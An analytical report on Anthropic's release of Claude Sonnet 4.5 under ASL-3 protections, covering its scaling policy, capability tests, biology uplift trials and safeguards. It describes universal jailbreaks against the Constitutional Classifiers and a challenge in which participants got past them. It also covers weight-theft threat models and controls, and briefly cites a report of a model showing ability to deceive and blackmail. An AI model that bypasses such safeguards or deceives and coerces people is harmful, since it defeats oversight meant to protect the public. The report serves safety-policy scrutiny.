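# Anthropic's decision to release Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 protections

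## What are ASL-3 protections, and when did Anthropic's policy require them?

On 29 September 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large language model, under a set of safeguards that it calls the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard. The company had not found that the model could give serious help to someone trying to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It applied the safeguards because, in the words of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, "we cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks". (A system card is the document a developer publishes alongside a model, reporting its tests and the reasons for release.)

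Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), or RSP, took effect on 14 May 2025 and governed the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The policy is voluntary, and its central public commitment is not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic lists version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still treats its ASL-3 protections as a minimum, but it no longer fixes lists of controls in advance for more capable models.

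### Safety levels and capability thresholds

An ASL Standard is a numbered set of protective measures, and a higher number means stronger protection. Each standard includes deployment measures, which limit what users can do with the model, and security measures, which protect the model's weights. The weights are the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone who stole them could run it without safeguards.

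Before October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" to label both models and safeguards. Since then the term has covered only safeguards, though press coverage often kept the older sense. For example, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) said the company classified a model at Level 3 on a four-point scale. The distinction matters because a company can apply ASL-3 safeguards to a model without having decided whether the model is dangerous enough to need them.

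What triggers a move to a higher standard is a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance. Anthropic set two for weapons:

- **CBRN-3** is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. It requires both halves of ASL-3.
- **CBRN-4** is the ability to substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic expected it to require ASL-4, whose contents it had not yet set out.

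An appendix defines both thresholds more concretely. For CBRN-3, it compares what would-be attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding, up to a year and no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic concedes that this difference is hard to measure in practice. The working definition of CBRN-4 is a model that lets a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

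Two further thresholds concern the automation of AI research. The lower one is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that reaches it requires ASL-3 security and a written case that the company has dealt with the risks of models pursuing their own goals. However, the CBRN thresholds drove the company's ASL-3 decisions in 2025.

### From first check to release

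Anthropic begins with a preliminary assessment. Staff check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through a full assessment, which may not be the last model released. Either of two findings is enough for a model to count as notably more capable.

The first is a gain of four times or more in Effective Compute on automated tests in risk-relevant domains. Effective Compute expresses an improvement in performance as the amount of extra training computation that would have produced it. A new model counts as a fourfold gain if the older model would have needed four times its original training computation to match it on the relevant tasks, even if part of the improvement came from better algorithms and the new model used much less computation than that. Anthropic called the measurement an open research question and kept the option of replacing the metric.

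The second is six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Elicitation means drawing more ability out of a model after its main training, for instance with better prompts or with software that lets it use tools. Anthropic counts this in calendar time because it has no good way to measure the gains directly. The interval was three months until October 2024, when the company lengthened it, saying that the shorter cycle favoured frequent testing over thorough testing.

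If a model meets neither test, the policy requires no further testing, but the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, may still order a full assessment. Anthropic said Sonnet 4.5 fell below the "notably more capable" threshold.

A **comprehensive assessment** puts the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach any threshold, barring surprising advances in widely available techniques for improving it after training. That showing has four parts:

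1. Staff map the likely threats: who might attack, by what route, and at which step the model's help would count.
2. They run tests that give strong evidence the model lacks the necessary skills, and check that a low score reflects the model and not a badly built test.
3. They try to get the best performance a realistic attacker could get. Since an attacker might bypass the safeguards or steal the weights, they test "helpful-only" versions of the model, which have no training to refuse harmful requests.
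4. They forecast, informally, how far scores might rise before the next full round.

Most of the tests are what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. A low score on one of these shows that the model lacks a capability, while a high score means only that the test cannot rule the capability out. On a rule-in evaluation, a high score is positive evidence of the capability, so the threshold is higher and the model has to perform reliably. Even then, the result does not automatically settle whether the model has the capability. One set of virology tasks has both kinds of threshold. A score under 50% counts towards ruling out ASL-3 capabilities, a score over 80% counts towards ruling them in, and anything between calls for more evaluation.

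The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the capability decision. They receive a Capability Report containing the findings and an argument for a conclusion. If they decide to deploy the model, they share the decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

If the evidence convinces them that the model is far enough below the thresholds, ASL-2 still applies. If not, Anthropic commits to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", so doubt alone is enough to require ASL-3. In a footnote, Anthropic says it expects a long period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it cannot rule the risk out. An ASL-3 release is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and mostly indicates that the company's tests had stopped giving a clear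 answer.

Anthropic then documents how its protections meet the ASL-3 Standard in a **safeguards assessment**. The same two officers must approve the protections and reapprove them at least once a year. If Anthropic cannot meet the full standard immediately, it may use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking some responses or switching users to a weaker model in the risky domain. If those measures also fail, it must withdraw the model.

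In parallel, Anthropic must conduct a **follow-up assessment** to confirm that the model does not need ASL-4, using the same capability procedure with the higher thresholds. The rule about doubt seems to apply here too, so if Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-4, it would have to treat the model as having reached it. An ASL-3 release therefore requires both that the safeguards are good enough and that ASL-4 is unnecessary, and applying ASL-3 as a precaution does not establish the latter.

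### What ASL-3 adds to ASL-2

Under ASL-2, Anthropic trains models to refuse harmful requests, enforces a usage policy, runs automated misuse detection and offers channels for reporting flaws. Its security must stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 keeps these measures but also requires that the deployed model withstand persistent attempts at misuse and that the weights be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal them.

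When Anthropic announced the added deployment measures, it said they were meant to stop extended, end-to-end help with CBRN weapons. They do not cover other kinds of misuse, and they are not designed to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that the company expects a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make progress. To get them, that person would have to find a "universal jailbreak", a prompting technique that reliably defeats the safeguards across most questions in a field. The measures are therefore meant to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and short-lived.

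The main barrier is a system of filters called Constitutional Classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), staff wrote a "constitution" that sorts uses of the model into prohibited uses, clearly permissible ones, and ones that could be legitimate but touch on the threats of concern. They used it to generate artificial examples of each, then trained language models on the examples. The resulting filters scan the main model's inputs and outputs in real time and block a small class of content. At first they covered only biological weapons, which is narrower than the term "CBRN protections" suggests.

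Such filters also interrupt harmless conversations. When Anthropic launched Sonnet 4.5, it reported that it had halved false alarms since May. It let users continue a blocked conversation by switching to the older Sonnet 4, which it considered a lower CBRN risk.

Anthropic supplements the filters with several slower measures. More powerful classifiers review traffic after the fact. Anthropic pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report universal jailbreaks, and it hires outside firms to watch forums and black markets for other such jailbreaks. It can often repair a weakness in the classifiers within one to ten days, though a fundamental flaw might take weeks or months. Some vetted organisations with a legitimate need get access without the filters.

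The best published evidence from the time on how well the filters work comes from a public challenge. Anthropic asked people to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the filters. Of the 339 participants who got past the filters on the first question, four did so on all eight. Each of the four took an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. The filters were a real obstacle, but a determined and skilled person could get past them. Anthropic warned that the production filters might be less robust because they were smaller than those in the challenge and were designed to raise fewer false alarms.

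Anthropic's reading of its standard allows this. The company took "robust" to mean placing significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and it accepted weaker protection against attackers who need only a little help. The report acknowledges that a stricter reading is defensible.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. To access model weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Company devices block software that is not on an approved list. The least conventional control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Model weights are very large files, so a low enough limit would make copying them slow and give the company time to notice. Crouse (2025) highlighted this control in early coverage, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety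 Rules*. Anthropic described its implementation as preliminary.

ASL-3 security does not aim to stop everyone. Anthropic drew the line as follows:

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Terrorist organisations and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to build novel attacks |
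| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and insiders working for a state |
| State programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | |

Anthropic narrowed the insider category in version 2.2, eight days before it first activated ASL-3, and the change drew criticism. The company justified leaving the outside attackers in the right-hand column out of scope by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would not add much to their ability to do harm. If the follow-up assessment showed that a model could substantially help a state weapons programme, the argument for leaving targeted state attackers out of scope would therefore fail as well.

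### The first use of ASL-3: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. After launching Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 earlier that year, it had decided to give its next frontier model the stronger protections even if it had not yet established that they were needed. It wanted the safeguards ready before they became necessary, and it expected to learn from running them.

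The test results then also gave Anthropic a reason under its policy to use ASL-3 protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 calls the use of ASL-3 for Opus 4 a "precautionary, provisional action". Sonnet 4, released the same day, stayed at ASL-2.

Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had different results in an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only basic internet resources, scored 25% on average. The group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, or 1.70 times the control group's score, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times. Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

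Opus 4 therefore scored below the lower threshold, but Anthropic still declined to rule out ASL-3 because the result was too close. That seems right, given the small groups and a stated margin of 13 percentage points on both the Opus 4 and control scores. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, which was evidence against needing ASL-3. But after three days of testing, biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte saw substantially increased risk from Opus 4 in parts of the weapons pathway, and found Sonnet 4 much like its predecessor.

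To assess whether its models had reached the ASL-4 threshold, Anthropic ran automated biology tests and a separate exercise in which experts tried to use the models to design new threats. It concluded that Opus 4 was still far from that threshold.

Anthropic said it might lift the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the CBRN-3 threshold. Four months later, in explaining its choice for Sonnet 4.5, the company wrote that it had still not determined whether Opus 4, its successor Opus 4.1 or the new model had definitively passed the threshold.

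## Why did Anthropic apply ASL-3 to Claude Sonnet 4.5?

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic gave two arguments for using ASL-3 without clearly separating them. The first was that Sonnet 4.5 did about as well on the biology tests as Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and better on some, and those models already had ASL-3 protections. The second was that Anthropic could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. Both arguments lead to the same safeguards, but the comparison with the Opus models is weaker support than it seems.

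### Comparison and uncertainty

Anthropic expected Sonnet 4.5 to rival Opus 4.1 and prepared for an ASL-3 release. It then ran automated tests and compared the scores with those of older models. Because Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than Opus 4.1 on many of them, Anthropic concluded that it "requires deployment under ASL-3 protections". The company also called the step precautionary and provisional.

Anthropic had put Opus 4 under ASL-3 only as a precaution, so comparing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4 can justify only a precaution, although "requires" sounds like a finding that Sonnet 4.5 is dangerous. If further study had shown that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-3, matching Opus 4 would have become a reason to relax Sonnet 4.5's protections. Still, the comparison keeps Anthropic consistent, since it would have been strange to leave the filters off a model that did better on virus-related tasks than one that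 had them.

Under Anthropic's policy, the uncertainty argument is the one that counts, since doubt alone is enough to require ASL-3. That would apply to Sonnet 4.5 even if Opus 4 had never existed, and it explains the word "requires". Without the doubt, Anthropic could still have chosen ASL-3, because the policy lets it use a higher standard than it is sure a model needs, as it wrote when it launched Opus 4.

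Anthropic had already built the safeguards by September 2025, which made the precaution easier to take. According to its post *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (5 September 2025), only the Opus 4 family had the classifiers at that point. Sonnet 4.5 was therefore the first model outside that family to get them. Anthropic recommended the model for all uses in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, so the classifiers' false alarms probably affected many more people than before.

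Anthropic wrote that the Responsible Scaling Officer oversaw the decision and followed the company's protocols for precautionary cases. In May, Anthropic had described a fuller process for Opus 4, in which its Frontier Red Team tested the model and wrote a report, a separate internal team criticised the report, and the officer and chief executive decided on the basis of both. Its account of the Sonnet 4.5 decision is much shorter and mentions neither team.

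### The biology tests

Anthropic ran its ASL-3 biology tests on the final version of Sonnet 4.5 or on a helpful-only version made from it, and generally reported whichever scored higher. For most tests it gave the model extra software tools and "extended thinking", which lets the model reason for longer before it answers. Staff also studied failed attempts and rewrote the prompts. These steps push scores up, which matters because a low score is reassuring only if testers have tried hard to raise it.

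| Test | Mark set in advance | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form virology, task 1 | Below 0.50 counts towards ruling out ASL-3; above 0.80 towards ruling it in | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Long-form virology, task 2 | Same as task 1 | 0.88 | Lower than Opus 4 | 0.75 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.1%, the expert average | 39.7% | 42.9% | 41.1% |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Three of four | Similar | Three of four |

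The Virology Capabilities Test comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* describes it as a set of questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, many with images, written so that an internet search should not turn up the answers. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. Anthropic used the hardest version, in which a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

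Sonnet 4.5 scored nearly twice the expert average but slightly below both Opus models, so the claim that it matched or beat them does not hold for every test. This test also does little to separate models that need ASL-3 from those that do not. In May, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, both released under ASL-2, had also beaten the experts. By September, the company accepted that the test could no longer rule anything out and kept it mainly to compare models.

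LAB-Bench is a public multiple-choice benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse. Anthropic used four parts of it: interpreting figures, understanding laboratory protocols, working with DNA sequences, and planning molecular cloning (copying and joining pieces of DNA). Sonnet 4.5 reached human level on three of the four, just short of the threshold. This is not very reassuring, because Anthropic tested the model without search or bioinformatics tools, and a real user could have both.

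SecureBio's DNA-synthesis screening test concerns the checks that gene-synthesis companies run on orders. Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better on it than other recent Claude models but did not reach the threshold.

Sonnet 4.5 scored below the threshold on two tests, LAB-Bench and the screening test, and above it on the others. On a literal reading of how Anthropic defines rule-out evaluations, either of those two results alone could have cleared the model for ASL-2. Anthropic instead weighed all the tests together, which seems sensible because a model can be weak at one skill and still help an attacker with several others.

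### Why passing the virology mark did not settle it

The results on the long-form virology tasks are the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it had not determined whether the model crossed CBRN-3. SecureBio, Deloitte and the firm Signature Science helped build the two tasks, each about a different pathogen. The model uses software tools to work through a long series of steps, and graders score both its molecular designs and its laboratory protocols. According to Anthropic's figures, Sonnet 4.5 was the first Claude model to exceed the 0.80 rule-in threshold on both tasks.

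Anthropic reported Opus 4's score on the second task as 0.72 in May and 0.75 in September. Opus 4.1 scored lower than Opus 4 on that task because Anthropic had not used a helpful-only version, so the lower score may only reflect more refusals, not less ability. These problems don't change the result for Sonnet 4.5, but they make the size of its lead on the second task less certain than it appears in the table.

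A model can pass the mark without Anthropic declaring the threshold crossed, because the two officers who decide treat a rule-in result as one piece of evidence among others. They had already done this with Opus 4, which scored 0.83 on the first task in May. For example, Opus 4 beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, when Anthropic had set the level of concern at 27. (The company also thought that human grading made this test unreliable.)

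Anthropic has applied the 0.50 threshold just as flexibly. Claude Sonnet 4's scores on the two tasks, 0.55 and 0.635, were too high to rule out ASL-3. Anthropic still released it under ASL-2, mainly because of the uplift trial and the outside specialists' review. In practice, Anthropic has never chosen a model's safeguards based on these scores alone.

There are good reasons not to conclude from the virology scores alone that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the CBRN-3 threshold. CBRN-3 concerns what a person with basic training could achieve with a model's help, including obtaining materials and deploying a weapon. The virology tasks measure what a model can produce on a computer, with tools and prompts set up by professionals. The scores also seem to be best-of-five figures. Anthropic labels one "max of 5" and the other "pass@5", which usually means that at least one of five attempts succeeded.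 A novice with five different answers may not be able to tell which one is right, and Anthropic prefers the average score on another of its biology tests for this reason. A best-of-five score also doesn't show the reliable performance that a rule-in evaluation is supposed to require.

But Anthropic chose the 0.80 mark itself, knowing that the test was automated. In May, it wrote that rule-in evaluations typically involve trials with human participants. By September, it had dropped that remark and added that a rule-in result is not automatically decisive. If 0.89 and 0.88 do not amount to crossing CBRN-3, it is hard to see what score on an automated test would. The mark works more as a warning than as a rule, and calling it a warning would be clearer.

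Anthropic also had little reason to determine whether the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. It was already treating the model as though it had, so declaring the threshold crossed would not have added any safeguards and would mostly have made the existing ones harder to remove later.

### What Anthropic did not test itself

Although the threshold covers four kinds of weapon, all the published test results behind the ASL-3 decision concern biology. Anthropic does not run its own chemical weapons tests. It says that it prioritises biological risks, relies on partners for the rest and has some safeguards against chemical misuse. In May, Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute as sources for its view of chemical risk, but its September section on chemical risks does not name anyone.

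Anthropic leaves nuclear and radiological testing to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. The two have had a formal partnership since February 2024. To protect secret information, the NNSA gives Anthropic only general guidance and high-level metrics from its evaluations of the models. The two organisations use the results to design safeguards, but Anthropic does not publish them. This is probably the right way to handle nuclear secrets, but outsiders have to take the nuclear part of the assessment on trust.

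Anthropic puts biology first because a virus could spread far beyond its first target, while most other weapons have more local effects. Cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have also removed some of the practical obstacles that used to protect people. The gaps matter little for the ASL-3 decision, since doubt about one kind of weapon is enough to trigger the safeguards. They would matter more for showing that a model was safe across all four kinds of weapon.

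### From test scores to the laboratory

Anthropic acknowledged in the Sonnet 4.5 system card that its tests reveal little about real attacks. It did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge. Most of the experts it surveyed thought "tacit knowledge", which people pick up by doing the work, was important, but some thought others overstated it as a barrier. Anthropic was also unsure how improvement on a test translates into real-world uplift, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates.

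In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial in which some participants could use Claude and others had only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign that Claude helped. However, both groups did surprisingly well, which suggested that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. The trial had only eight participants and used fairly basic protocols, so it could not show much either way. Anthropic then co-sponsored a larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

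Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026, nearly five months after the release of Sonnet 4.5, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only teaching was safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models.

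The trial included Opus 4, Sonnet 4, and rival models from Google and OpenAI, with Opus 4.1 added for the final week. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial roughly measured what novices could do with the Opus models if nothing blocked the answers. Anthropic had left that question open in May.

The models made no detectable difference on the main measure, which was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 who had the internet but no models (6.6%). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing and maintaining human cells, where 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059), but it was significant among people who stayed for nearly the whole trial (79.7% against 62.5%). People with models also got further through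 the individual steps of most tasks, even when they did not finish.

So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to a language model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, which suggests a modest benefit but is also consistent with none.

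That upper limit is only roughly comparable to the 2.8-fold uplift that Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its own trial, because Anthropic graded written plans while Hong and colleagues counted successful laboratory work. Still, the result makes it less likely that the mid-2025 models had crossed CBRN-3, at least for laboratory work.

Tests done on a computer had very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity-related problems. The assisted novices beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

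The laboratory trial points to the same problem. The models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials in the cloning task. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner may not know enough to spot a bad answer or ask a good follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

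A high score on the virology tasks is therefore weak evidence about novices. But these findings do not show that novices cannot overcome a lack of tacit knowledge. More than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor.

The trial may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Two-fifths of the participants with models never uploaded an image, though a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose the problem. More practice or better software could increase the benefit. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in other ways, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Sonnet 4.5, which scored higher than either Opus model on the virology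 tasks, came out too late to be included.

Many specialists had expected the models to help more. Before they knew the results, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's forecasts. They also judged that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

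One of the trial's authors discussed its lessons in a post for the evaluation group METR (2026). Companies could once cite biology tests on which their models did worse than experts, but models now beat experts on most of them. Laboratory trials could replace those tests as evidence, but this one took four people more than a year, and a company usually has at most a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The author recommends running such trials about twice a year and building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. This assumes that a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after release, which Anthropic could do with Sonnet 4.5 as long as nobody stole the weights.

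## Did the lighter testing follow the policy, and did it rule out ASL-4?

Anthropic relied on automated tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on comparisons with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It ran no uplift trial and asked no outside experts to test how much the model could help someone build a weapon. Its policy allowed this lighter testing as long as Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" than the last model to go through a full assessment, and it probably was not. But Anthropic also wrote that it could "confidently rule out" a need for ASL-4, and its biology results do not support that much confidence.

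### What Anthropic skipped

For Opus 4, Anthropic had used human testers for both ASL-3 and ASL-4. The planning trial and Deloitte's review mainly concerned ASL-3. To check for ASL-4, Anthropic had a specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spend two days discussing the design of new biological weapons with several helpful-only versions of the model. The specialist found that Opus 4 could help in at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which was a long way from the threshold. Two days with one specialist is not much evidence about what a state weapons programme could do, but a specialist, unlike an automated test, can follow up on a promising answer.

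Anthropic first dropped this kind of testing in August 2025, for Opus 4.1. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) stated that the model met neither criterion for being notably more capable than Opus 4, so the policy required no new tests. Anthropic voluntarily ran some automated tests, but none that needed human participants.

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic added a second set of AI research tasks and a staff survey, both of which it had skipped in August. The system card calls the testing "comprehensive automated testing". This is easy to confuse with the comprehensive assessment defined in the policy, which Anthropic did not carry out.

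### Was the model "notably more capable"?

In the addendum for Opus 4.1, Anthropic named the comparison model and addressed both criteria. For Sonnet 4.5, it wrote only that the model did not meet the threshold.

The time criterion is easy to check. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 just over four months after Opus 4, and the policy allows six.

The other criterion is a fourfold gain in Effective Compute. Anthropic published no figure for it, but its earlier estimates allow a rough check. In an appendix to the policy, Anthropic estimated that between 2018 and 2024, larger training runs multiplied the effective compute of frontier models by about 4.2 a year, better algorithms by 2.8, and improvements made after the main training by 3, for a combined factor of about 35. At that pace, effective compute would have grown roughly 3.5 times in the 130 days between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, or 2.4 times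 without the improvements made after training. Ordinary progress over that period would therefore fall short of the trigger, but not by a wide margin.

Anthropic's launch post called Sonnet 4.5 "our most capable model". This does not contradict the judgement, since a company's best model need not be a fourfold advance, but it makes the missing figure more noticeable. Sonnet 4.5 roughly doubled Opus 4's result on one test of AI research skill and did slightly worse than Opus 4 on the Virology Capabilities Test. Whether these results amount to a fourfold gain depends on how Anthropic weighs the tests, and it has not published the weights.

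When Anthropic quoted the rule in the system card, it replaced one sentence with an ellipsis. That sentence lets the Responsible Scaling Officer order a comprehensive assessment at their own discretion. The omission doesn't change what the policy required, but it makes the outcome look automatic, because someone who read only the card would not learn that the officer could have ordered one and did not.

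Anthropic most likely followed its testing policy. The policy required no further tests for a model below the threshold, and it does not mention uplift trials by name even for a comprehensive assessment. Anthropic did more than it had to. However, outsiders cannot verify its judgement that the model was below the threshold. The officer who oversaw the release is also one of the two people who interpret the policy where it is ambiguous. Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and a reviewer could ask for the Effective Compute figure.

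### Weaknesses in the rule

The rule is based on how far a model has advanced since the last full assessment, not on how close it is to a dangerous threshold. A modest advance is safe to approve without another full assessment if the last model was far below the threshold, but the same advance could cross the threshold if that model was just short of it. A footnote in the policy partly addresses this by letting the officer limit further training when a model is barely below a threshold.

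It also handles progress made after pretraining badly. Anthropic defines Effective Compute by the performance of a pretrained model, meaning one that has finished its main training but not the later stages that turn it into an assistant. Gains from those later stages seem to fall under the second criterion, which only counts months. On that reading, a company could make a model much more capable through later training and release it after five months without having to do a full assessment.

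The policy is least clear about ASL-4. The follow-up assessment for ASL-4 uses the same procedures as any other capability assessment, and those start with the "notably more capable" check. This could mean that a model below that bar needs nothing more, because the full assessment of Opus 4 already covers it, or that every such model needs its own confirmation. The text fits the first reading slightly better, but Anthropic acted more in line with the second, since it ran automated ASL-4 tests on Sonnet 4.5 and drew a conclusion from them.

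### The biology evidence on ASL-4

The main automated test for CBRN-4 is a set of six computational biology tasks that Anthropic developed with Faculty.ai. A model has to use specialist software and large databases to work through problems in analysing and engineering pathogens. Outside partners helped set a lower and an upper bound for each task. Anthropic explained in August that a model scoring under the lower bound clearly cannot do the task, and a model scoring over the upper bound is succeeding. The stated criterion for ruling out ASL-4 is a mean score under the lower bound.

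Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5 was clearly below the bar on tasks 1, 5 and 6. On tasks 3 and 4, a number of its answers scored above the lower bound, and Anthropic wrote that the means and medians stayed below the upper bound. That is an easier standard than the one it had set, because a mean between the two bounds meets it but fails the stated criterion. For task 2, Anthropic didn't compare the scores with either bound in the written results, and reported only that Sonnet 4.5's mean was similar to or lower than that of earlier models. In May, half of the answers from Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 on this task had been above the lower bound. The caption to the chart of results repeats the count of three out of six.

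Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 had been below the threshold on four of the six tasks. Task 3 appears to be the one whose result changed. Each attempt scores either 0 or 1, so a few extra successes can shift the average a lot.

Anthropic still concluded that the model "remains well below our ASL-4 rule-out thresholds". The results it describes do not justify "well below", because the model was clearly below the threshold on half the tasks and the results on the other half were uncertain.

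An uncertain score on a rule-out test is not evidence that a model has the capability. Some of the high scores probably reflect data leakage, where a model finds the answer in published papers or remembers it from training. Since CBRN-4 is partly about new threats, such scores overstate the danger. But leakage also makes the test worse at ruling anything out. Anthropic's assessment had also changed. In May, it judged that Opus 4 was "still substantially far away" from helping to speed up this kind of work, but by September it thought Sonnet 4.5 was "trending towards" being able to.

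The other ASL-4 biology test is a set of SecureBio questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.48, the same as Opus 4.1 and within the margin of error of Opus 4's 0.45. Anthropic gave the result little weight. The test has no pass mark and no measured human baseline, and SecureBio expected experts to score only about 10%, so the models had probably surpassed experts some time ago.

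Anthropic treats a score similar to those of earlier Claude models as weak evidence against ASL-4. It also pointed out a flaw in this approach, which it called "frog-boiling". A series of small gains can carry models past an important line without any single comparison revealing it. In May Anthropic used Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 0.41, for the comparison, but by September it was using the Opus models.

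The case that Sonnet 4.5 had not reached CBRN-4 therefore relied heavily on Opus 4. Anthropic had found that model far from the threshold, and Sonnet 4.5 did not seem much better at biology. The argument is reasonable and its conclusion was probably right, but "confidently" is too strong, because Anthropic described its own work on ASL-4 threats as "still preliminary" in the same document. A different answer would also have created a serious problem for Anthropic, because it had not yet worked out what ASL-4 safeguards would be.

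### The AI research tests

Anthropic also labels its harder AI research tests "ASL-4 evaluations", which is confusing because they check for AI R&D-4, the lower of the two AI research thresholds in its policy. That threshold requires ASL-3 security, which Sonnet 4.5 already had, and a written case about misaligned goals. Only the higher threshold, AI R&D-5, which concerns a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, requires ASL-4 security.

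| Test | Mark | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software tasks | 22.5 of 45 | 20.4 of 45 | 18.4 of 42 |
| Speeding up language model training | 4× | 5.5× | 2.5× |
| Getting a weaker model to do better at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.475 |
| Writing a compiler, advanced tests | 90% | 29.7% | 8.3% |
| Second research suite | 0.6 | 0.514 | 0.507 |

The software tasks come from real bug reports and should each take a person more than an hour. Sonnet 4.5 solved an average of 45.3% of them over ten runs. The tasks are a proxy for an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Under the policy, a model below that checkpoint cannot have reached either AI research threshold. Anthropic could have stopped testing there, but it wrote that its models were "arguably at this point" and went on to the harder tests.

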